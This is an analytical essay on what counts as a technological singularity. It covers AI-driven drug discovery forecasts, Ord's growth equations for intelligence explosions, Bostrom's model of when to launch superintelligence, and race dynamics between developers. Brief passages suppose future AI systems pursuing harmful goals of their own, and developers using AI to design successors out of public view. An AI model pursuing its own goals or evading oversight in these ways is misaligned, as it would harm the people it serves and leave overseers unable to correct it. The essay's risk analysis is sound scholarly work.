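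Amodei based the tenfold figure partly on his observation that the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or lengthy searching. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them at once.

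He was very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments have to be repeated and each repetition takes time. But he was open to getting 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. The two positions are compatible if the delay is fixed but the amount of work that can be done during it is almost unlimited. They also fit the worked example, where running more trials in parallel produces more cures in ten years but none in one year.

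The argument from CRISPR is weaker than it looks. In hindsight, it is easy to see that the pieces were available, but a researcher in 1990 would have had to choose them from thousands of others that led nowhere. A very capable AI might choose better, or it might need to test a great many of them in the laboratory. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to the essay, argues that many of biology's bottlenecks are physical rather than computational. Biologists still can't reliably predict whether a plant gene moved into a bacterium will produce a working protein. The reply calls for faster experiments and better measurements, which would provide the data for more powerful AI.

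Amodei argued convincingly that trials are slow in large part because they test drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so it takes a huge study to tell whether it is worth having. By the rule of thumb above, a drug with three times the effect needs only a ninth as many patients. Covid vaccines won approval in nine months, and he thought two would have been enough. For strong drugs, he expected the whole process to take about a year.

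That would remove most of the ten years in the example, but the vaccines were an unusually favourable case. Infection was so common that researchers soon had enough cases to compare the groups, and governments wanted the result urgently. In a slow disease, even an excellent drug takes time to work. Amodei's forecast for ageing depends on finding reliable stand-in measurements, and he admitted there was no guarantee that biology would allow everyone to live as long as they want.

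His 5 to 10 years also start only when powerful AI arrives, a condition that headlines tend to omit. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that, at an Anthropic event in June 2026, he said he did not expect the compressed century within the next two years but thought it might come in a decade. The following month he said that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress a year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He blamed the abilities of current AI, the ways researchers use it, and the infrastructure around science.

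### AI-designed drugs and the latest promises

In 2025, Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Says AI Could Shorten Drug Discovery From Years to Months* reported that no AI-designed drug had completed a successful clinical trial. Since then, zasocitinib, an AI-designed daily pill for psoriasis, has succeeded in two Phase III trials with 693 and 1,108 participants. Takeda, the drug's Japanese owner, found that after 16 weeks, 71 percent of patients taking it in one trial and 69 percent in the other had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11 and 13 percent on a placebo and 32 and 30 percent on apremilast, an older drug.

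BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes another Phase III study, this one against Sotyktu, a newer competitor. At 16 weeks, over 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, more than two and a half times the rate on Sotyktu. American regulators should decide on approval in the first quarter of 2027.

This is strong evidence that AI can help design a very good drug. It is weaker evidence that AI can work out what causes a disease, because drug companies already knew that the protein that zasocitinib blocks was a promising target. Most patients in these trials did not reach completely clear skin, and the drug is a daily treatment, not a cure.

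Rentosertib is a bolder case because AI helped choose the target as well as design the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which the lungs gradually scar. Existing drugs can slow the disease but don't reverse it. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) reports that patients taking 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start. Patients on a placebo lost 20.3 millilitres, according to *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior.

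Scarred lungs don't usually recover, so an improvement is exciting. But the trial had only 71 patients, divided between several groups, and lasted 12 weeks. The new trial will treat 320 patients for a year each at 47 Chinese centres. If it succeeds, the lead investigator's estimate suggests approval in 2029 or 2030. Even if the AI did its part quickly, patients outside the trials will wait several years for the treatment.

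Demis Hassabis, who cofounded DeepMind and shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, has made the largest promise. He runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of AlphaFold and whose stated mission is to "Solve All Disease". NDTV Profit's *Can AI Solve All Disease?* reports that the company has raised another $5 billion, after $2.1 billion in May 2026. Its drug candidates have done well in the laboratory but have not yet been shown to work in people. Hassabis originally expected the first human trials by the end of 2025, but CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* reports that in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026.

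Hassabis told Bloomberg that he wanted to cut drug discovery from years to months, perhaps less. In the worked example, this would remove nearly all of the first four years and leave the other ten. Isomorphic also hopes to design drugs more accurately, which could do more good by reducing the number that fail. It has not yet shown that its drugs fail less often, and can't until they have been through trials.

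Amodei also predicted, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's share sale, that four diseases would stop being major unsolved problems for medicine in less than ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (November 2026). That is a weaker claim than predicting cures. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude had discovered a molecular machine that may be a new way of editing genes. If it proves useful, it would be the kind of discovery his tenfold estimate depends on, but one possible example isn't enough to show whether the rate of discovery has changed.

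### Understanding a disease and curing it

The disease test requires both understanding and cures, but medicine has often had one without the other. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind found that oranges and lemons cured scurvy, nearly two centuries before chemists isolated vitamin C. Edward Jenner began vaccinating people against smallpox in 1796, when nobody knew what a virus was. The breast cancer drug tamoxifen started out as a contraceptive called ICI 46,474. It failed at that, and the company shelved years of research on it, according to HCPLive's *Faster Better Cheaper*. People later went back to the drug and found that it was useful against cancer.

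Scientists can also understand the cause of a disease for a long time without being able to cure it. Researchers found the gene responsible for Huntington's disease in 1993, and there is still no cure. Scientists identified the hepatitis C virus in 1989, and more than twenty years later companies produced drugs that, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*, cure about 95 percent of patients.

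AI could widen this gap in both directions. A network might pick a molecule that cures a disease when nobody can say why it works. It might also explain a disease in detail years before a treatment finishes its trials. If the test is meant to show whether the world has changed, cures should count and explanations shouldn't. Explanations would still matter, mainly because they help researchers choose drugs that are less likely to fail.

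"All disease" is also too strict a test. In Amodei's hopeful list of what a compressed century would bring, some rare cancers remain, and he thought damage from existing Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. His best case could pass a test that required reliable prevention or cure of most major diseases.

### The four combinations

With the disease test read in this way, the two criteria allow four possible worlds.

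| | Most major diseases remain | People can prevent or cure most major diseases |
|---|---|---|
| **People are still the better designers of AI** | AI is a useful assistant in both kinds of work | Specialised medical AI, or patient human research, has beaten disease |
| **Machines are the better designers of AI** | Successors arrive quickly while treatments wait for trials, or nobody asks for treatments | Better designers have built machines that cure people, or medicine got there separately |

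AI could pass the disease test without being able to design its successor. A medical system could choose drug targets, design molecules and predict side effects even if it could not write the code that trains it. Human engineers would build each new version, which is why some opponents of general AI propose medical AI as an alternative. AlphaFold was a step toward such a system, and it changed biology without being able to do AI research.

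As an example of the bottom left world, suppose machines pass the design threshold in January 2030 and design an excellent drug for every major disease the same day. On the figures above, the first of these drugs would reach patients in January 2040. If each generation of AI took six months to produce the next, there would be twenty more generations by then. Someone using the disease test would see no singularity that decade, and would probably have missed the easiest time to decide whether the twentieth generation should exist.

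The bottom left world could also last much longer than that. Chan and colleagues note that AI might become superhuman in narrow areas long before it is superhuman in general, and that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. The owners of the machines might also use them for something else.

AI that designs better AI would still make cures more likely because, as Chalmers points out, better designers could build other capable machines. But the link between designing better AI and curing disease is too weak for either to serve as a test of the other.

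The top right world also shows a gap in the disease test. By Amodei's figures, cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year for decades. If that continued, they would be more than three quarters lower by 2100, without dramatic help from machines. If other diseases declined in the same way, medicine would eventually pass the test, but hardly anyone living through those 75 years of small improvements would call them a singularity. To exclude this case, supporters of the test have to say how fast the cures must come.

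## The view that a singularity is a pattern of growth

A third view defines a singularity only by the speed and shape of growth, regardless of who designs the machines or what the machines do for the sick. In its strictest form, this means a mathematical singularity, where growth passes every finite level before some finite date.

Hardly anyone expects a singularity in the strict sense of infinite progress in a finite time. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings of the term and named supporters for all but this one, which he thought few people, if any, found plausible. He complained that the word had led critics to assume that every technological singularity involves infinite progress, and so to ignore the whole subject as physically impossible. Chalmers distinguished the strict sense from the intelligence explosion he argued for.

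The mathematics is still useful because it shows what would have to happen inside the loop to produce runaway growth rather than just very fast growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) worked out the conditions for each.

### The growth equation

Economists usually model the feedback with a single equation. If A is the quality of AI software, then

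rate of improvement = k × (A to the power q)

The constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, q, measures how strongly better AI speeds up its own improvement. (Ord writes it as r, a letter that other researchers use for a different quantity.) When q is 0, better AI doesn't speed up improvement, and quality rises by the same amount every year. When q is 1, doubling the quality doubles the rate of improvement, which gives exponential growth. When q is 2, doubling the quality quadruples the rate.

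Suppose that the first doubling takes one year whatever the value of q. The later ones then go very differently:

| q | Each doubling takes | Years to reach 1,024 times the starting quality | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Twice as long as the last | 1,023 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 75 | None |
| 1 | The same time | 10 | None |
| 1.1 | 7% less time | 7.5 | After 14.9 years |
| 1.5 | 29% less time | 3.3 | After 3.4 years |
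| 2 | Half the time | Just under 2 | After 2 years |

Each doubling takes longer than the one before if the exponent q is below 1. If q is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised that setting the exponent to 2 produced a singularity. He then showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) that any value above 1 does so, though the date is further away for values closer to 1. With q at 1.01, it would be about 145 years off.

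In one standard model of research, q depends on two opposing effects. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Twice as many researchers usually do less than twice the work, because they duplicate one another's efforts, and λ (lambda) measures how much the extra labour adds. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and β (beta) measures how quickly. In this model, q = 1 + λ − β, so q is above 1 only when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when their ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Ord points out that A in this model is the efficiency of the software, so the amount of AI labour explodes, not its intelligence. He treats the result as a lower bound, since the machines could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

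An earlier model shows why handing research to machines might change the shape of growth. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. People working at a steady pace add knowledge at a steady rate, so computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research instead, faster computers add knowledge faster, and speed goes to infinity at a definite date. If people and computers both contribute, that date comes exactly one ordinary doubling time after the computers' contribution equals the people's, or two years after if computer speed had been doubling every two years.

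Moravec immediately called his main assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He tried weaker versions and still got a singularity when total computing power grew as the square of knowledge, but not when it grew only in proportion to knowledge.

### Very fast growth that never becomes infinite

In the equation above, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this comes from the equation's use of powers of A. Real growth need not follow that form, and other equations give growth that eventually exceeds every exponential but stays finite at every date.

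His main example is a rate of improvement proportional to A times the logarithm of A. This could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the total, because they learn a little from one another. Suppose A starts at 2 and takes a year to reach 4. It then squares every year, going to 16, 256 and 65,536, and passing 4 billion in the fifth year. This growth is fast, but there is no date at which A becomes infinite. Small changes to the assumptions change this result. Moravec found in 2003 that squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back, while a little more duplication between researchers could slow growth to below exponential.

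Kurzweil expected growth to stay finite. According to Ord, he argued in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec that this form was more plausible than an exponent above 1 because it avoided the infinity. He found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

An equation can describe growth for years even if it eventually predicts an impossible infinity. In 1960, the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two students fitted such an equation to 24 estimates of the human population over about 2,000 years, and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the equation was closer to the actual population in the 1970s and 1980s than many projections by demographers. Around 1993, the population began to grow more slowly than the equation predicted, partly because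 birth rates were declining.

As Sandberg describes, the economist Michael Kremer later proposed that such growth comes from a loop in which larger populations produce more inventions and better technology supports larger populations. The loop weakened when people stopped turning greater wealth into more children. An AI loop would weaken in the same way if the machines' owners stopped reinvesting each gain in AI research.

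### Why the length of the loop matters most

The growth equation treats improvement as smooth, but developers have to design, train and test each AI system before it can help with the next. Ord compares this with the howl that builds up when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, short enough for a smooth equation to describe well, whereas one generation of AI can take months.

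Suppose that q is 2, but a new system arrives only at the end of each year and adds the square of the present quality. Quality then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in four years. Smooth growth with the same exponent and the same first doubling time reaches infinity after two years, when the yearly version has reached only 6. The yearly version never reaches infinity, because a finite number of finite steps has a finite total. The same is true of any other rule, however steep, as long as the generation time stays above some minimum.

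Ord's theorem gives two conditions. Growth in generations has a mathematical singularity if and only if it meets both:

- The generation times have a finite sum, even over infinitely many generations.
- Capability rises without bound from one generation to the next.

Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 years and so on add up to two years, so infinitely many generations fit into that time. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their sum grows without limit, and only finitely many generations fit before any given date. Ord calls the requirement that the sum be finite the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.

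Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the generation times shrink as 1 year, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, while each system multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its present level. Capability that starts at 1 goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after just over two years it has 620 digits, but there is no singularity. In another example, the generation times shrink very slightly faster (the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years), while the gains in capability keep getting smaller (1, then 1/2, then 1/3). Capability reaches only about 500 after a century, then passes every finite level in the following seven months.

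The second process is a singularity in the strict sense, and the first would be a far greater shock to anyone living through it.

The difference arises because a curve can get steeper if each step rises further or takes less time. No single step can rise infinitely far, so only steps that take less time can make the curve vertical.

People who track doubling times or growth rates could easily mistake accelerating growth for a singularity. Suppose that each yearly generation squares the quality of the one before, from 2 to 4, 16 and 256. Quality doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and four times in the third. The average doubling time falls from twelve months to six and then three, heading towards zero, but each generation still takes a year, so no singularity is coming. Growth rates that rise from 10 percent a month to 20 and then 30 are not a sign of one either. Ord suggests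 requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

### A singularity in four years, and how a floor prevents it

Ord's example of a shrinking loop goes back to Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers. Suppose AI systems design computer chips and run on the chips they design. Each design takes two years of their working time and doubles the speed of the chips. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the second takes one calendar year, the third half a year and the fourth three months. The total approaches four years, and infinitely many doublings happen before then.

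These round figures match a version that Yudkowsky gave in 1996, which Chalmers quotes, not Solomonoff's own. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years when people did the research, and every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. He calculated when the artificial community would become infinitely large. If each year's spending could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at starting prices, it took 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it took 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it took 21.51 years, less than five times as long as with the full amount.

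Solomonoff did not expect the infinity to occur. He wrote that infinities like this in science usually mean that the equations are ceasing to be valid. In the 11-year case, he thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold.

The chip example fails in practice because faster chips speed up only the designers' thinking. Somebody still has to make the chips. Suppose, then, that no generation can take less than three months:

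| Speed, compared with the start | Years needed if the loop keeps shrinking | Years needed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 2 |
| 4 times | 3 | 3 |
| 8 times | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 16 times | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 32 times | 3.88 | 4 |
| 256 times | 3.98 | 4.75 |
| About a million times | Just under 4 | 7.75 |
| Infinite | 4 | Never |

The two columns are identical until 3.75 years, when speed is 16 times its starting value. After that, the version with the floor doubles four times a year, which is 16-fold annual growth. This is extremely fast but ordinary exponential growth, so it has no singularity. The growth rate depends heavily on the floor. With a floor of one year, speed would only double annually, while with a floor of one month it would grow about 4,000-fold a year.

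The three-month floor also makes the size of each gain important again. In Chalmers's example, each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last and twice as fast. Without a floor, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years, even if each gain in intelligence were only 1 percent. With the floor, the machines would be 16 times as fast after 3.75 years but only about 1.5 times as intelligent, and their intelligence would then grow by 46 percent a year.

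### What is growing

There is no agreed unit of intelligence, and whether a singularity occurs can depend on the measure chosen. For example, if an AI system gets 90 percent of a fixed list of tasks right and its accuracy rises by one percentage point a month, it starts with one mistake in every ten tasks. The number of tasks per mistake rises to 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten months, when the system makes no mistakes. This number follows the growth equation exactly, with q equal to 2, even though the system has only improved from 90 to 100 percent on one list of tasks.

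Ord borrows a distinction from physics for such cases. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had singularities at both the edge and the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the one at the edge came from the choice of coordinates, whereas no change of coordinates removes the one at the centre. An infinite time between failures is like the singularity at the edge.

His warning applies to the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress used by the research group METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might handle much harder problems.

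The choice of scale can decide whether Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds, but it matters less here. Elo chess ratings are logarithmic, so if a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, its rating rises in a straight line. But taking logarithms can't hide a true singularity, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. So people who disagree about whether progress is exponential may only be using different scales, while people who disagree about whether it is heading for infinity usually disagree about the progress itself.

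The harder problem is that one ability could grow without limit while others don't, as with design skill and medicine. Unlimited computing efficiency would solve many problems, but much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a program can check the answer. Ord thinks performance might level off on tasks without such a check. In that case, machines would still not be better than people at everything, even after a singularity in efficiency.

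### Ceilings and phases

Ord expects something to stop the growth of capability at a finite level, and he lists several possible ceilings:

- Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.
- The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, which limits the energy and materials available.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
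- The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computing power.
- Training data may lack information that people never write down.
- Progress may stall even earlier because of weaknesses in the AI system that started the process.

An intelligence explosion could end at any of these limits, and different explosions could end at different levels. Discussions of the subject often assume that an explosion would continue to the first of these limits.

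Ord also thinks a lower limit on generation time is particularly likely. Some improvements complete a cycle in seconds, as when an AI system rewrites the simple program that supplies its instructions. Better training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The fast cycles improve only a small part of the process, and the possible improvements to that part would soon run out.

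If each generation improves capability by a fixed proportion, the floor and a ceiling together give a history with four phases, which Ord numbers from zero:

- In phase 0, people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- In phase 1, AI takes over more and more of the work and the generation time falls, so growth is faster than exponential.
- In phase 2, the generation time has reached its floor, and capability grows exponentially at the pace of machines.
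- In phase 3, capability approaches the ceiling and levels off.

In the chip example, phase 1 lasts 3.75 years. If speed could never exceed about a million times its starting value, phase 2 would last roughly another four years. Some writers in Sandberg's survey place the singularity near the end of such a history, when growth begins to slow.

### Growth after the design threshold

Three versions of the chip example all start with machines passing the design threshold on the first day. In the first, the loop keeps shrinking, and speed reaches a mathematical singularity after four years. In the second, the loop can't get shorter than three months, and speed eventually grows 16-fold a year. In the third, chips hit an abrupt limit at ten times their starting speed, and progress stops before the fourth doubling is complete. All three meet the narrow criterion from the first day, because machines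 are already the better designers.

After three and a half years, the three versions also have the same history. Speed has risen eightfold, and the doublings have taken 24, 12 and 6 months. No measurement of past growth could show which version people were living in. Ord likewise concludes that a singularity depends on the whole future course of the curve, so growth over a limited period can be evidence for one but cannot confirm it or rule it out. Near the borderline, tiny differences decide the outcome, and measurements of AI capability are rough. The strict definition is therefore nearly useless as a warning, but people could check the narrow criterion by comparing machine designers with human ones.

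The strict definition also leaves out some of the changes people care about most. If AI made progress ten times as fast and did nothing else, the growth curve would keep its shape, so this would not count as a singularity. People would still have to absorb a decade of advances every year, a pace that Ord already considers dangerous. The looser idea of an intelligence explosion covers this case. Whether machines that had passed the design threshold would cause an intelligence explosion depends on how short they could make the loop and how much each generation added.

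## The case for building machines that out-design us

Most people who want machines to design better AI hope this would lead to superintelligence, which would cure diseases, create wealth and defend people against dangerous technology. Many also think that somebody will build superintelligence whatever they do, and a few would welcome it even if it replaced humanity.

### Risky surgery for a fatal condition

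Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, replied that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thought superintelligence could cure all diseases and make old people young again. He therefore compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease rather than to someone playing Russian roulette. An operation might kill the patient today or give them many years of better health, but without it the disease will probably kill them within months.

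Much of Bostrom's earlier work gave great weight to people who might live in the far future. Here he counted only people alive now, and left later generations for another paper.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Suppose people have m years left on average without it, and M years if it arrives and goes well. If the chance that it kills everyone at once is x, launching gives an average of (1 − x) × M years. That is more than m whenever

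x < 1 − m/M

Bostrom set m at 40, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30. For M, he assumed that medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. Since 1 − 40/1,400 is 0.971, launching raises expected life at any risk below 97 percent.

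The 97 percent depends on defeating ageing. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

One critic on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the formula equates a 97 percent chance of killing everyone with the certain death of 97 percent of people and long lives for the rest. Hardly anyone would accept the second, and the first also risks leaving nobody to carry on. Bostrom answered that he meant the model to show only that launching raises average life expectancy at any risk up to 97 percent, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it means that the 97 percent figure is not a guide to whether to launch.

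### How long to wait

In later models, Bostrom considers when to launch the system. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but people die in the meantime. In the basic version, everyone alive has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year until launch.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 percent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting for the first year cuts the risk by two percentage points. During that year 2.5 percent of people die, but a fifth of them would have died in the catastrophe anyway, so the net loss is also about two points. The best wait is therefore only eight months, and the risk at launch is still 19 percent. If the risk started at 50 percent, the best wait would be 9.4 years, and the risk at launch would again be 19 percent.

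Discounting future years makes people more patient. If each year of life is worth 3 percent less than the year before it, 40 years are worth only 18 of today's years, and 1,400 are worth 33. The highest risk at which launching immediately beats never launching falls from 97 percent to 44 percent, and the eight-month wait grows to 2.6 years. Bostrom then supposed that life after launch would be twice as good, which removed the wait. When he also allowed for people valuing each extra year less as their lives get longer, the best wait was 1.1 years.

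His more elaborate model assumes that safety research becomes much more productive once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, building it takes five years, and the risk falls by 5 percent of its remaining value each year. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent for a year, and slowly after that. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best policy is to pause for 1.3 years after building the system, until the fast progress ends. The risk at launch is then about 20 percent.

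If developers could skip the first five years, the best policy in the model would be to do so and then pause for the same 1.3 years, even though the risk at launch would be 26 percent. Bostrom described this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning building quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

The policy depends on his guess about when safety research works best, and on developers agreeing to pause and doing so. He noted that the leading company is only a few months ahead of its rivals, which is less time than the pause would take. A company could also delay releasing an AI that designs other AIs while using it internally to design its successor, so the pause would have to cover that work too.

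### What the calculation leaves out

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people want more than years of healthy life, including for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that although love for one's children is a reason to wait, love for one's parents is a reason to hurry. He agreed that the wish for humanity to continue needed a separate analysis.

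Another commenter thought that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom said he didn't endorse counting only living people as a complete moral view, but thought it deserved some weight alongside others. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. A defender of this approach cited a survey in which people, when asked simply, did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad.

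But the answer changes even if people value future generations less than their own. One commenter reran the basic model assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for later generations. The eight-month wait became 11 years, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. That 10 percent is 112 years, nearly three times what people can expect now.

The basic model also exaggerates the harm of a short wait, even for people who care only about the living. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, because most people are not yet old. The model assumes 2.5 percent. With the lower rate, the best wait is again about 11 years, or somewhat less because the people now alive will age.

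For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, the drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys civilisation first. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs that background danger against the danger of launching AGI. The last row of this table makes the same comparison, assuming for illustration that the background danger is 0.1 percent a year. In every row, the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year.

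| Assumption | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's basic version, with 2.5% of people dying each year | 8 months | 19% |
| The same, with each later year worth 3% less | 2.6 years | 15% |
| People give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations | 11 years | 6% |
| 0.75% of people die each year, as they do now | 11 years | 6% |
| Only humanity's survival counts | 29 years | 1% |

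Some people also lose much more than others by waiting. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that the model assumes for everyone after a successful launch, so they lose no expected life by waiting another year. On the same assumptions about safety research, a person with a 10 percent chance of dying this year would be best off if the launch came as soon as the risk fell below 48 percent. Bostrom recognised this conflict and argued that giving extra weight to the worst off, many of whom are old, sick or poor, would favour an earlier launch.

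The comparison with surgery breaks down over consent. A heart patient chooses to risk only their own life, whereas a launch risks everyone's, including those of people who feel well and have refused. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complained that Bostrom did not mention consent. Häggström thought that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should consent first. A supporter of speed could answer that nobody asks the dying to consent to a delay either, but a delay leaves them where they would have been without AI, while a failed launch takes away decades that other people would otherwise have lived.

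Häggström also accused Bostrom of giving himself deniability, since he could say that a reckless conclusion was merely the output of a calculation. Bostrom did write that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. That disclaimer is honest but much less memorable than the slogan, and Bostrom told Kulveit it was plausible that people would quote the paper carelessly.

### Whether the cures would come in time

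Bostrom assumes in his formulas that death rates fall on the day of a successful launch. But elsewhere in the paper, he expects medical gains from slightly weaker AI to arrive slowly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then time to reach most of the world. Superintelligence might shorten the trials, but in the earlier drug example, testing and review still took ten years even with instant discovery.

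Suppose that a launch succeeds but death rates stay at Bostrom's 2.5 percent a year until the cures arrive. The highest risk at which launching immediately still beats never launching then changes as follows:

| Result of a successful launch | Limit without discounting | Limit with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Death rates fall at once | 97% | 44% |
| They fall after 10 years | 96% | 31% |
| They fall after 20 years | 95% | 21% |
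| They fall after 30 years | 94% | 13% |
| People gain only 20 years, and ageing continues | 33% | 15% |

For people who value distant years as much as near ones, a delay hardly matters, because a life of 1,400 years makes up for almost any wait. With discounting, a 20-year delay cuts the limit by more than half. A delay also weakens the argument on behalf of the old and sick, because someone with a 10 percent chance of dying each year has only about a one in three chance of surviving for ten years.

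The averages assume that everyone gets the treatment. If only a tenth of people did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years. The formula would still allow a 77 percent risk, even though the other nine tenths would bear that risk and gain nothing.

Bostrom's argument is also about superintelligence, not machines that merely pass the design threshold. Those machines would save lives only if they led to others that were good at medicine, and people might develop good medical AI without them. He accepted that an effective anti-ageing treatment from another source would favour launching superintelligence much later. He thought it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years. His case for speed therefore rests partly on the assumption that narrower medical research will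 fail.

### The hopes of the companies, and defence against other AI

The AI companies hope for more than longer lives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that aligned AI would advance science, develop new therapies, create material abundance and help people with difficulties in their lives. Amodei, at Anthropic, has promised a century of biological progress in a decade.

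These benefits would be enormous, but most would still be available after a delay, so they are reasons to build the machines eventually more than to hurry. They also depend on the machines being aligned. Pachocki himself thought the next few years deserved most of the attention, because the transition has to go well before anyone can enjoy the benefits.

He considered defence the best argument for quickly training much smarter models. AI systems are becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and future ones might pursue harmful goals of their own or help people make dangerous pathogens. People would need powerful AI to secure infrastructure, stop hostile AI agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection.

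This argument favours speed, because a defence has to be ready before the attack. But each stronger model also means that the next defence has to withstand stronger attacks, at least once criminals or hostile governments obtain something similar. And a model can defend people only if they can trust it. Pachocki believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He warned against using defence as an excuse for recklessness, and called racing ahead whatever the consequences absurd.

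A company could follow his argument without racing, by using its best existing models to secure critical systems. That work doesn't require a machine that can design its own successor, and he thought there was now only a short time to do it.

### If others will build it anyway

The rivalry argument is that refusing to build superintelligence would not prevent it, because a competitor or another country would build it instead. A careful developer that refused would give up its influence for nothing, and a less careful one might build it first. Bostrom made a version of this argument when he warned that a pause could drive work underground or towards less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

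The argument can be sound for each developer and still lead all of them to a result that none of them wants. Suppose two companies can each race or hold back. The chance of catastrophe is 2 percent if both hold back, 10 percent if one races and 20 percent if both do. Each company values a catastrophe at 0, a good outcome in which neither gets ahead at 100, winning at 120 and coming second at 80. Multiplying by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives these expected values for the first company:

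| | The other company holds back | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 98 | 72 |
| **It races** | 108 | 80 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race, and each ends up with 80 when it could have had 98 if both had held back. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls this a collective action problem and proposes that governments solve it together.

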